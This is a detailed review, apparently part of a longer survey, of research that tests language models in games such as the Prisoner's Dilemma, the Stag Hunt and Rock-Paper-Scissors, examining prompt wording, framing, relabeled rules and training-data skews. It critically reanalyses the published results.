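In the Stag Hunt without reasoning, the Python version left the order effect as large as before. GPT-4o chose A in 21% of replies when A came first and 77% when B did. Bullet points narrowed the gap to 26% and 53%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Python version nearly removed the order effect (66% and 58%), but it also cut GPT-4o's cooperation rate from 70% to 38%. Bullet points left the cooperation rate almost unchanged. Testers who used only one layout would therefore have reached different conclusions about how cooperative GPT-4o was and how much it depended on order, depending on which layout they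 chose.

Adding the game's name left the payoffs unchanged but could prompt the model to draw on training data about the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the order effect disappeared. A's share of replies was 50% in both orders without reasoning and, on average, within two points of 50% with reasoning. In the Stag Hunt the effect shrank without reasoning, but with reasoning GPT-4o still chose A in 26% of replies when A came first and 56% when B did. Herr and colleagues attribute the improvement to memorized solutions. Memorization would presumably help less in the Stag Hunt, which has two equilibria, than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one standard answer for a selfish player.

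The layout results apply to one model from 2024. Neither Herr and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues compared layouts on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026.

### The surrounding story

Setting a game in a story changes much more of the prompt's text than swapping letters does. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari put GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 through four games, each set in five stories. The players were heads of state at a summit, chief executives of two firms, industry leaders discussing environmental rules, teammates competing for a promotion, or two friends. Each model answered 300 times for every combination of game and story, or 6,000 times in all. The prompts told the models to think step by step but allowed only a single letter as the answer, so the models wrote out no reasoning.

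The robustness scores in the previous section came from this experiment's business and friends stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 defected when given the business story but cooperated when given the friends story. All three models cooperated most overall with the friends story. LLaMa-2 varied its play more gradually across games than GPT-4 did, but its play also depended more on the story.

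Lorè and Heydari then asked whether the stories or the games influenced each model more. They fitted an equation that predicts cooperation from the game and the story, and measured how much worse it fits, on average, without each individual game or story. For GPT-3.5, the average story mattered about three times as much as the average game. For GPT-4, the games mattered more. But these contributions add up to the equation's overall fit, which was only about 0.05 out of 1 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.46 for LLaMa-2 and 0.88 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and the stories and games together explain little of the variation in its choices.

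GPT-4's response to the games may not have been very strategic either. Outside the friends story, it mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. The largest payoff in all four games is 10 points, which comes from mutual cooperation in the first two and from defecting against a cooperator in the other two. A player would show the same pattern if it chose whichever action could earn 10 points, without considering what the other player was likely to do.

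### Are story effects mistakes?

One defence of the models is that a story can give a player a reason to expect cooperation. Whether that expectation justifies a different action depends on the game.

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *q*. With Lorè and Heydari's payoffs, the average number of points is:

| Game | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperating pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|
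| Stag Hunt | 2 + 8*q* | 3 + 2*q* | *q* is above 1/6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 + 3*q* | 3 + 7*q* | never |

In the Stag Hunt, a story that raises *q* from 10% to 90% changes the best choice from Hare to Stag, so GPT-4's greater cooperation with friends in that game might be reasonable. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the advantage of defecting is 1 + 4*q* points, which grows as the friend becomes more trustworthy. The friend also cannot retaliate in a later round, because the prompts specify that the players meet only once.

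A better defence is that the story changed what GPT-4 was trying to achieve. The prompts in Lorè and Heydari's appendix support this. The chief executive aims to maximise the firm's profit, while the friend aims to choose what is best for the friendship and fits the player's own values. On this reading, the two prompts pose slightly different problems, even though their payoff tables match.

But the friends prompt also says that points measure how well an action serves the friendship and those values, and the text that follows asks for the highest possible score. Taken literally, the 10 points for betraying a friend already include any damage to the friendship. When the researchers separately asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it wrote that the friendship would still matter even if GPT-4 ended up with fewer points, which counts the friendship twice. The literal reading is also odd, because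 it makes betrayal the best thing for a friendship. A model would cooperate whether it followed the spirit of the story or overlooked the definition of points.

Ordinary concern for the friend's points doesn't fully explain the result. If GPT-4 valued them as much as its own, it would try to maximize the pair's total. When the friend cooperates, that total is 10 points if GPT-4 cooperates and 12 if it defects, because the defector gets 10 and the friend gets 2. When the friend defects, the total is 12 if GPT-4 cooperates and 6 if it defects. Such a player should cooperate only if it thinks the friend has less than a 75% chance of cooperating. To cooperate with a friend who is certain to cooperate, it would have to value each of the friend's points more than five thirds as much as one of its own.

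A dislike of coming out ahead of a friend would explain GPT-4's choices better. Defecting against a cooperator gives the player 5 extra points and an 8-point lead, so the gain would vanish if each point of the lead bothered the player as much as losing five eighths of a point. A rule against betraying friends, or a habit of continuing stories about friends in the usual way, would also produce these choices. The cooperation rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

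People respond to such framing too. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), the journal version of their study, compares the results with human experiments. In one of these, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) found that people chose differently in a Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether the experimenters presented it as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavor. This makes the models' behavior less surprising, since they learned from human writing. Such behavior would even be an advantage in a model meant to simulate people in an experiment, but cooperating is still not a best response for a player who wants only points.

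The two versions of the paper also interpret the same results differently. The 2023 version calls the models' dependence on context a lapse in rational behavior and concludes that language models are unfit for strategic interaction. The 2024 version says departures from equilibrium should not count as irrationality and suggests models could assist human decision-making. Both versions warn that an opponent could manipulate a model by choosing the story.

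That possibility is a reason for testers to care about story effects even when they come from a change in values. If a user tells a model to treat a deal as a matter of friendship, the user may want it to cooperate. But if the user asks for profit and the other side then describes the deal as one between friends, the same change in play costs the user money. Lorè and Heydari tested only stories in the system prompt, so their results do not show how much a story from an opponent would change a model's play.

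### Rewritten instructions and temperature

Some researchers reword the whole prompt. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games in which ten copies of a model play one another. Most of the games last 20 rounds, and the results are converted to a score from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the instructions in four ways, checked the rewrites by hand, and compared the scores from these and the original.

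Scores also vary when the wording stays the same, so the useful comparison is with repeated runs of the original prompt. The following are standard deviations in points, for a selection of the games:

| Model and game | Same wording, five runs | Five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Diner's Dilemma | 2.8 | 23.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, Divide the Dollar | 0.3 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, Public Goods | 3.6 | 10.6 |
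| GPT-4o, El Farol Bar | 22.1 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, Battle Royale | 26.0 | 19.1 |

In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally. Each player does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. The benchmark gives higher scores for ordering the expensive dish. GPT-3.5's scores varied far more between wordings than between runs. So did Gemini-1.5-Pro's scores in Divide the Dollar, where players claim shares of a fixed sum and get nothing if their claims add up to more than that sum. Its score ranged from 62.1 to 100 depending on the wording. In the last two rows, scores varied so much between runs that the differences between wordings are not evidence that the wording had an effect.

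The standard deviation can also miss a shift in the average. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-4o's standard deviation was not much larger between wordings (11.3 points) than between runs (8.3 points). But its five runs with the original wording scored between 3.5 and 23.5, while all four rewrites scored between 33.5 and 50. The original wording apparently made GPT-4o more cooperative than any of the rewrites did.

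Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is robust to prompts, but they also report that wording can significantly change its performance. The second statement fits their figures better. They suggest that some of the rewrites may have introduced misleading information, in which case the test would partly measure how accurately GPT-4 rewrote the prompts. All ten players also received each rewrite, so it changed the instructions of a model's opponents as well as its own. A small change in how each copy plays can grow over 20 rounds as the copies react to one another.

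Temperature had little effect on GPT-3.5 in most games. Its overall score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across six temperatures from 0 to 1. The exception was a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-3.5's score in that game rose from 48.0 at temperature 0 to 65.4 at temperature 1.

LLaMA-3.1-70B's performance depended much more on temperature. In the El Farol Bar game, players choose between going to a bar and staying at home, and the bar is pleasant only if at most 60% of them go. LLaMA scored 6.7 at temperature 0 and 64.2 at temperature 1. The best strategy is to go to the bar with 60% probability, but copies of one model that choose without randomness may all go or all stay at home. This cannot fully explain LLaMA's low score, because GPT-4o scored 66.7 at temperature 0. Still, testers should try more than one temperature in games that require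 a mixed strategy.

Some features of a model's play can stay the same when the wording changes. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did well in repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, which reward self-interest, and badly in games that require coordination. This pattern was stable across their robustness checks. A model can consistently do better in some types of games than others even if its choice in a particular game depends on which letter comes first.

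### Language

Herr and colleagues, Lorè and Heydari, and Huang and colleagues wrote their prompts in English, so their results do not show whether a model plays the same way in another language. Han and colleagues' 2026 payoff-scaling test covered more than one language, but comparing payoff scales is a different test from translating a game while keeping its payoffs fixed.

A translation test also has to make sure that the translated prompt still describes the same game. Herr and colleagues' English prompt, for example, calls the other person both a "fellow player" and an "opponent". Using one neutral word for both would remove a hint of rivalry, while using a word for "enemy" would strengthen it. The payoffs would stay the same either way, but a change in play could come from the translator's choice of words rather than the language itself. Using several independent translations would help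 separate these two causes.

### Assigned identities

A tester can also give the model an identity before the game starts. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was a cooperative assistant, a selfish and greedy assistant or a mathematician. The cooperative role improved its scores in the three games where cooperation benefits everyone, and the selfish role lowered them in almost every game. These two roles are instructions about goals, so a model that plays differently may just be following the prompt. The mathematician role is closer to a change of identity alone, and it raised the overall score by only 0.6 points, compared with 12 points for asking the model to think step by step.

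Assigning a model a demographic identity is a stricter test, because a person's sex or religion does not change the payoffs. Jia and colleagues added demographic traits to the prompts and estimated how strategically each model then played. GPT-4o's estimated level of reasoning was higher with female traits than with male ones, and the open model Gemma's was higher with a heterosexual identity than with other sexual orientations. Minority characteristics also affected DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest players overall. A model that plays well without an assigned identity may therefore play differently with one.

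The estimates need careful reading because they come from the models' choices, not their written reasoning. Jia and colleagues use a model of human play in which level-0 players choose at random and higher-level players respond to those at lower levels. If a level-*k* player expects an action to earn *U* points, it chooses that action with a probability proportional to exp(*γkU*), where *γ* measures how much payoffs matter in the setting. Higher-level players therefore respond more sharply to expected points. For each game, the researchers find the average level and *γ* that best fit the observed choices.

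This method assumes that players care only about their own points. If an identity made a model more generous, the model would choose the highest-scoring action less often, which could lower the estimate of its reasoning ability. A difference between male and female identities might therefore come from a stereotype about how well men and women reason or about what they want. Games in which the selfish and generous choices are the same, such as Prisoner's Delight, would help to tell these apart, because a generous player would have no reason to choose differently.

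## Familiar games with altered payoffs or labels

A model that defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma may have compared the payoffs, or it may be repeating an answer from its pre-training data. The move is the same either way, so a test that uses only the standard game can't distinguish calculation from recall.

Disguising a familiar game can limit recall. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describe the dilemma without naming it or mentioning prison, and the models answer "B" or "Y", for blue or yellow. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) likewise replaces the usual names of the moves in Rock-Paper-Scissors. But a model may still recognize the payoffs, and researchers can't tell how much recognition affects its choices unless they also test the same game under its usual names.

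Another way is to use games that few people write about. Each player can rank the four outcomes of a two-by-two game in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the two rows or the two columns leaves the game the same, so there are 576/4 = 144 types. *TMGBench* (2024) includes all of them and adds five computer-generated stories for each classic game. A model may do worse on an obscure type because it has no memorized answer or because that type is harder.

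A counterfactual game is a famous game with altered payoffs or action labels. The tester can compare how the same model plays the original and the altered version, which differ in one respect. A model that relies on recall should keep giving the original game's answer even when the change has made it wrong.

### The matches and the scripts

Georgousis and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all models from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.7 and 4 played both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Matches lasted 16 rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 24 in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The researchers used a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a prompt to consider several perspectives. They ran five matches per pairing, or two when each move came from a majority vote among several replies.

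Each model played against other instances of itself and against four scripted opponents. The first script played the equilibrium of the one-round game, so it always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chose each move with equal probability in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The second repeated a fixed cycle of moves. The third played the best reply to the model's most frequent move, and the fourth played the best reply to the model's latest move.

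Georgousis and colleagues call the last script a variant of tit-for-tat, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it does not reward cooperation. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so both this script and the one that looks at the most frequent move should defect almost throughout. The scores are consistent with this. Claude 3.5 and Llama cooperated in every round with their own copies but earned only about 30 points against the "tit-for-tat" script, when they could have earned 64 against a genuine tit-for-tat player. Three of the four scripts therefore test much the same thing, and none tests whether a model can build cooperation with a partner that reciprocates.

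The researchers recorded points, cooperation rates and invalid moves. Invalid moves were too rare to matter, at less than 1% for every model in both games. They also measured "opponent comprehension", the earliest round after which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. This measure is seriously flawed, and points and cooperation rates are better evidence. A player who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma or always chooses Hare in the Stag Hunt never earns less than its opponent in any round, so it gets the best possible result without understanding anything.

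### Changing the Prisoner's Dilemma

The first alteration keeps the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma but calls the moves Stag and Hare. The second keeps the original move names but uses the payoffs of the Stag Hunt. The third changes both, which makes it an ordinary Stag Hunt. A model could recall advice about that game too, so the third alteration is not necessarily the hardest.

Some of the published captions must be wrong. Two players who always cooperate earn 64 points each with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and 96 each with the Stag Hunt payoffs. The results captioned as the label-only change show 96 points at a cooperation rate of 100%, which is possible only with the Stag Hunt payoffs. The results captioned as the joint change show 64, so these must be the real label-only results.

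That leaves two sets with Stag Hunt payoffs, and it is unclear which set used which names. Assuming that two captions were swapped would settle this, but the paper's comments on efficiency call the sets "pd-alt" and "sh", which suggests that the one captioned "payoff-based" was the ordinary Stag Hunt.

The table shows each model's average points against copies of itself, across the nine pairings of the three prompts, without majority voting. Two players who always defect, or always hunt hare, would earn 32 in every column.

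| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Same payoffs, Stag and Hare | Stag Hunt payoffs, captioned "label-based" | Stag Hunt payoffs, captioned "payoff-based" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 64.0 | 61.7 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude 4 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 70.8 | 56.9 |
| Claude 4, thinking | 36.7 | 34.6 | 77.3 | 71.7 |
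| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| Mistral Large | 61.6 | 53.4 | 88.2 | 67.8 |

Changing only the labels made little difference to most models. The exception was Mistral Large, whose average cooperation rate fell from about 86% to 57%. This supports Georgousis and colleagues' conclusion that the label change mainly affected weaker models. The results don't support their further claim that stronger models took longer to work out the scripts, which appears to rest on results with the wrong caption. In the actual label-only results, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 adjusted to the always-defecting script within about two rounds, as they had with the original labels.

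The scores of 96 do not show that the models adapted to the new payoffs, though the researchers describe them as a shift away from the logic of defection. Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama had already cooperated with their copies in every round of the original game, so they only had to continue. A program that always cooperates, whatever the payoffs, would have produced the same two scores, 64 and 96.

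Claude 4 with thinking provides better evidence. With the plain prompt, it never cooperated with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the Stag Hunt payoffs, it cooperated in every round in one set of results and in about 60% of rounds in the other. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed its play and earned about 40 points when 96 were available. Either recall of the Prisoner's Dilemma or caution could explain this. Hare is the safer move, and a model that expects its opponent to choose Hare has a reason to choose it too, although over 16 rounds it could risk a point or two to test whether its opponent would cooperate.

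Names can matter a great deal, since Mistral averaged 88.2 in one set and 67.8 in the other with the same Stag Hunt payoffs. The explanation depends on the captions, which are uncertain. If the higher score came from the ordinary Stag Hunt, Mistral cooperated more in each game when the names matched the payoffs, as recall would predict. If it came from the version with the names Cooperate and Defect, those names raised cooperation under both sets of payoffs. Mistral would then have been responding to the meaning of the words, which doesn't require remembering a particular game.

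The matches against scripts are hard to interpret because the scripts changed along with the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply to Stag is Stag, so the script that plays the best reply to its opponent's latest move now copies that move. In the set captioned "payoff-based", Claude 3.5 with the plain prompt averaged 59.2 points against this script, with a standard deviation of 33.6. Two matches of 96 points and three of about 35 would give almost exactly these figures. The large spread therefore probably comes from whole matches settling on Stag or on Hare rather than from erratic play within a match.

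The equilibrium script also seems to have switched from always defecting to a mixed strategy. If it chose Stag a third of the time, either move would earn the model an average of 1 + 5/3 = 2.67 points a round, or about 43 in a match. The models' scores cluster around that figure. A script that chose at random gave the models little to understand, yet Georgousis and colleagues take the models' late "comprehension" of it as a sign that the new game was harder to understand.

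### Reversing Rock-Paper-Scissors

The relabeled version of Rock-Paper-Scissors reverses every rule, so Rock beats Paper, Paper beats Scissors and Scissors beats Rock. In a second version, the result of Rock against Paper counts triple. A third version combines both changes.

The script that repeats a cycle gives the clearest test of recall. Suppose a model predicts the script's next move correctly but replies by the familiar rules. It expects Rock and plays Paper, which now loses. A perfect record of 24 points would turn into −24, while a player who chose at random would average zero. These are the average scores against this script:

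| Model | Normal game | Triple payoff | Reversed rules | Both changes | Reversed rules, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0 | −4.0 | −4.4 | −8.6 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 13.6 | 35.0 | −12.4 | −13.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 19.6 | 28.0 | 2.2 | −8.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 4 | 18.2 | 34.4 | −2.6 | 7.4 | 15.8 |
| Claude 4, thinking | 19.2 | 30.6 | −7.2 | −16.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8 | 13.8 | −7.4 | −12.6 | −4.0 |
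| Llama 3.3 | 14.8 | 15.2 | −7.4 | −16.2 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | 34.8 | −12.4 | −11.6 | −6.2 |

The first four columns use the plain prompt. The highest possible score is 24 with ordinary payoffs and 40 when one result counts triple.

With the plain prompt, every model did worse under the reversed rules, and seven of the eight scored below zero. Negative scores are more informative than low ones because they suggest that the models were using information about the opponent in the wrong way. Claude 3.7's score dropped by 26 points. Its scores varied a lot between matches, and there were only five matches in each game, but the standard error of the drop is about 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

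A model can also lose if it applies the new rules correctly but responds to the script's last move instead of predicting its next one. Suppose the cycle runs Rock, Paper, Scissors. The model answers Rock with Scissors, but the script then plays Paper, which now beats Scissors. In the normal game, the same habit would produce ties. This could explain the results of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had not done very well against the cycle before. It is a less natural explanation for Claude 3.7 or Mistral, whose scores in the normal game show that they had often predicted the next move.

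Recall of the old rules seems to have interfered with the models' play in some matches, but they didn't follow those rules throughout. With the plain prompt, every model except Mistral still averaged between 5 and 11 points under the reversed rules against the script that counters the most frequent move.

Against an opponent that repeats a scripted cycle of moves, changing labels exposes weaknesses in reasoning more than changing payoffs does, contrary to what Georgousis and colleagues conclude. Tripling a payoff doesn't change which move beats which, so a model that knows the script's next move can reply as before. Claude 3.7's 35 points in the tripled-payoff game are therefore evidence that it predicted the cycle, but they don't show that it recalculated its replies. Reversing the rules changes every correct reply, and the version that combined both changes also produced negative scores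 for most models.

### When Rock against Paper counts triple

The triple payoff does change the equilibrium. Suppose the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. A player's average payoffs are then:

- Rock: *s* − 3*p*
- Paper: 3*r* − *s*
- Scissors: *p* − *r*

The game is still symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is zero. In an equilibrium that uses all three moves, each move must earn zero on average, because a player would otherwise drop the worse ones. The third line gives *p* = *r* and the first gives *s* = 3*p*. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the equilibrium is Rock 1/5, Paper 1/5 and Scissors 3/5.

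Scissors is the most common move at equilibrium, even though it never wins or loses 3 points. Paper looks attractive because it can win 3 from Rock, but this also makes Rock risky to play and Scissors more useful as a defence against Paper. Georgousis and colleagues state that the equilibrium is no longer even but do not calculate it. They expect a good player to favour the moves with higher rewards, and would take such a shift as a sign that the player is sensitive to the payoffs. By that standard, a model that correctly leaned towards Scissors might fail the test, while one that leaned towards Paper might pass.

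A player who keeps to the old even mix is now easy to exploit. An opponent who always plays Paper wins 3 points, ties or loses 1 point, each a third of the time. That averages (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point per round, or 16 points over 24 rounds.

Total scores near zero don't show that a model stayed close to even play, though Georgousis and colleagues cite them as evidence that many models did. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a model playing its own copy with the same prompt will average zero whatever it does, because whatever one copy wins the other loses. Every move also averages zero against an opponent who plays the new equilibrium. In both cases, a model would get the same average score whether it mixed evenly, mixed correctly or always chose Rock.

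The paper's detailed results omit the frequencies of the three moves, which would settle the matter. There were enough matches to distinguish the even mix from equilibrium play. Over five matches, or 120 moves, a player using the even mix would choose Scissors about 40 times and an equilibrium player 72 times. If the moves were independent, the count for the even mix would vary by only about 5 between sets of five matches.

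If the frequencies did turn out to be even, recall would be only one possible reason. A model can read the reversed rules in the prompt, but it needs some algebra to find the new mix, so it might understand that the game has changed and still fail to solve it. It is also unclear how much room the models had to work out the answer. The paper gives a limit of 50 output tokens, but its figures for points per thousand tokens imply that many matches used much more than that limit would allow, and it doesn't specify whether those figures include the prompts. Asking each model to calculate the equilibrium before playing would help to separate a failure of arithmetic from a failure to notice the change.

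*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that models reason rather than recall. It argues that the models met opponents and situations they could not have memorized, that each family of models had its own style, and that their written explanations changed as they noticed patterns in the opponent's play. The novelty of the opponents is the strongest of these points, but a model can handle a new opponent with a memorized rule such as tit-for-tat. Different training can also produce different styles with or without reasoning. In the reversed game, most models given the plain prompt lost even to a simple opponent, so success in a familiar game with new opponents does not guarantee success when the rules change.

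### Whether more reasoning helped

Georgousis and colleagues argue that deeper reasoning does not reliably improve strategic play and may prevent cooperation. Their main evidence is that Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often defected against their own copies and scored little more than 32 points, while Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama scored 64.

Defecting here isn't clearly a mistake. The prompt instructs each model to maximize its own points, but doesn't state that the other player is a copy or how likely another round is. By contrast, the prompt in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) states that the game will probably continue, which makes cooperation easier to justify. Without this information, a model that treats every round as possibly the last has some reason to defect.

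A player that doesn't know which kind of opponent it has met should still usually try to cooperate in a match of this length. Claude 3.7 usually cooperated with the always-defecting script for two rounds before giving up, and so scored only 2 points less than if it had defected from the start. With its copy, the same willingness to cooperate gained it an extra 32 points.

But the models that defected recovered much of the loss in games against the scripts. Against the cycle of cooperation and defection, always defecting earns the maximum of 64 points. With the plain prompt, Claude 4 with thinking earned 63.4, compared with 54.8 for Claude 3.7 and 52.0 for Llama. The average scores against a copy and all four scripts add up to 209.0 points for Claude 3.7 and 198.4 for Claude 4 with thinking, a much smaller gap than the results against copies suggest. A genuine tit-for-tat script would have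 widened the gap, and another defector would have narrowed it slightly, so a ranking of the models depends heavily on the choice of opponents.

Comparing Claude 3.7 with Claude 4 is also a poor test of reasoning, because the two differ in their training. It is fairer to compare the same model with and without thinking. Claude 3.7 cooperated perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma either way. Thinking lowered Claude 4's average in that game from 42.0 to 36.7 but raised it in both sets with the Stag Hunt payoffs, from 70.8 to 77.3 and from 56.9 to 71.7. Those averages come from matches with very different outcomes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, one would expect a player that pays more attention to payoffs to cooperate less where defection is dominant and more where cooperation is an equilibrium, which matches the direction of these changes.

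Chain-of-thought prompting had its largest effect in the reversed Rock-Paper-Scissors. It raised Claude 3.7's average against the cycle from −12.4 to 18.4, and both versions of Claude 4 also went from losing to winning. It did not help Claude 3.5 or Llama. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which compares six models with people in the same two games, found that reasoning models did better when the best move was analytically obvious but had trouble inferring and adapting to an opponent's strategy. The reversed game requires both skills. The newer Claude models could already predict the cycle in the normal game, so chain-of-thought prompting may have helped them mainly by making them check the rules they were given.

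## Skewed training data and narrow training opponents

Training can mislead a model through its recall of famous games, but a model can also pick up bad habits from games that nobody has written about. If a developer trains it on only a few games, on examples where the same answer is nearly always right, or against a single opponent, it may do well in training and play badly afterwards.

### Four skews and how to test for them

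The tester trains two copies of one model, one on skewed data and the other on balanced data, with the same number of examples and the same training settings. Both copies then play new games, known games with the action labels swapped, and games against opponents that neither met in training. Chance also affects training, so each version needs several training runs.

The training data may contain too few kinds of game. A model that has played only competitive games has had little reason to learn to coordinate. To test for this, the tester can train one copy of the model on competitive games and another on a mixture, then give both an unfamiliar cooperative game. Counting the games in the training data doesn't show how varied they are, because games with different names may require the same skill. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *R-Diverse* with models that generate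 their own reasoning questions for training. The questions looked varied but increasingly required the same skills.

Training data can also be skewed because one action is correct too often. In Herr and colleagues' answer key for the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the selfish action is correct in 75% of the configurations. A model trained on those answers could score 75% by always defecting. In their Stag Hunt, the split is even.

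An extreme case shows how a tester could find out what such a model has learned. Suppose that cooperating is the dominant action in every training example, and that the prompt always calls it X and lists it first. Four different rules would earn a perfect score in training, but three changes to the game tell them apart:

| Rule the model learned | Cooperating is now called Y | Cooperating now comes second | Defecting is now dominant |
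|---|---|---|---|
| Choose X | wrong | right | wrong |
| Choose the first option | right | wrong | wrong |
| Always cooperate | right | right | wrong |
| Compare the payoffs | right | right | right |

A model may also train against only one kind of opponent. To test the effect, the tester trains one copy of the model against a single opponent and another against a varied group, then has both play the same game against opponents neither has played. If the game also changed, a poor result could come from the new game or the new opponents.

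Finally, an opponent can influence the training data. If a developer trains a negotiating model on records of its past deals, the people it dealt with helped produce that data. To test for this, the tester trains two copies of the model, one on records of games against an opponent trying to teach it a bad habit and the other on records of games against an ordinary opponent.

### What instruction tuning changed in Llama-3-8B

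Herr and colleagues examined how fine-tuning affects the biases described earlier. They compared the base version of Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They did not train a model or skew any data themselves. Each version answered 20 times, without reasoning, in each of the usual 16 configurations of the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

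Only the order of the options significantly affected the base version's choices. The fine-tuned version's choices depended about equally on the order and on whether it was prompted to prioritize its own gain or the common gain. It therefore still had a significant positional bias and had also gained a behavioural bias. Payoff bias was not significant in either version, but this is not reassuring, because a model can avoid payoff bias by ignoring the payoffs.

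Herr and colleagues report that fine-tuning weakened the biases overall, based on a fall in their average statistical significance. But that average can also fall when one bias is replaced by two weaker ones. Suppose two models both ignore the payoffs. The first always picks whichever option is listed first. The second picks A if A is listed first or the goal is its own gain, and B otherwise, as the model labelled Llama-3-8B did in the main experiments. The order changes the first model's share of A by 100 percentage points, while order and goal each change the second model's share by 50 points. Herr and colleagues measure significance by the negative logarithm of the probability that chance would produce such a split. With 320 replies from each model, the average significance of the three biases is more than a third lower for the second model.

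Instruction tuning also changes many things about a model at once, so the comparison cannot show which training examples created the new bias. There is little evidence on the effects of deliberately skewed training data. None of the experiments discussed in this section fine-tuned a language model on games where one choice, such as cooperating or taking the risk, was always right and then tested it on other games, so they don't show how far such a habit would spread.

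### Training on more kinds of game

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, did control the training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from 2025, on up to three games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a very small poker game) and Mini Hanabi. In Hanabi, players cooperate to play cards in the right order, but each player sees only the others' cards, so they have to give each other hints. Each training game was paired with a harder game of the same type that was used only for testing: Connect Four for Tic-Tac-Toe, Leduc poker for Kuhn Poker, and Simple Hanabi, a larger version of the game, for Mini Hanabi.

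The model learned by self-play. After each batch of games, training compared the points a player earned from a given turn onwards with the average for players in the same seat. An above-average result made the model more likely to repeat the move it made on that turn, and a below-average result made it less likely. Separate averages matter because one seat often has an advantage, such as moving first in Tic-Tac-Toe. Training lasted 200 steps, each with 128 records of play for every game in the mixture.

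The researchers then tested the models over 1,000 games in each setting. In competitive games the model played against strong programs, and in Hanabi it played with a copy of itself. A score of 0 is the worst performance they observed, and 100 is the theoretical optimum. Scores for competitive games are averages of the two seats.

| Games used in training | Connect Four | Leduc poker | Simple Hanabi |
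|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn Poker | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 16.3 | 46.2 | 33.9 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker | 17.9 | 30.0 | 11.5 |
| All three | 20.0 | 54.6 | 36.8 |

The last two rows seem to support training on a mixture. Adding Mini Hanabi more than tripled the score in Simple Hanabi and nearly doubled it in Leduc poker, even though Leduc is competitive. The model trained only on competitive games scored low in Hanabi, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a natural result of leaving cooperative games out of training.

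The first two rows contradict this explanation. A model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe or only on Kuhn Poker had no training on cooperative games either, but it scored almost 30 in Simple Hanabi. Training on both games together lowered that score to 11.5. If the reported improvements are in points, the untrained model scored about 14 in Simple Hanabi and 26 in Leduc poker, so training on the two games together brought almost no improvement in either. A lack of variety can't explain why training on two games gave a worse result than training on one. The two games may have interfered with each other during training, or results may vary a lot between runs. Repeating each run several times would help to show which.

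### Self-play against a fixed expert

Yuan and colleagues also trained two models against fixed experts instead of copies of themselves. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the expert was a search program that simulates 100 continuations before each move. In Kuhn Poker, it was a program that plays a Nash equilibrium strategy. These are the scores, again averaged over both seats where there are two:

| Test game | Tic-Tac-Toe, self-play | Tic-Tac-Toe, fixed expert | Kuhn Poker, self-play | Kuhn Poker, fixed expert |
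|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 0.0 |
| Kuhn Poker | 38.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
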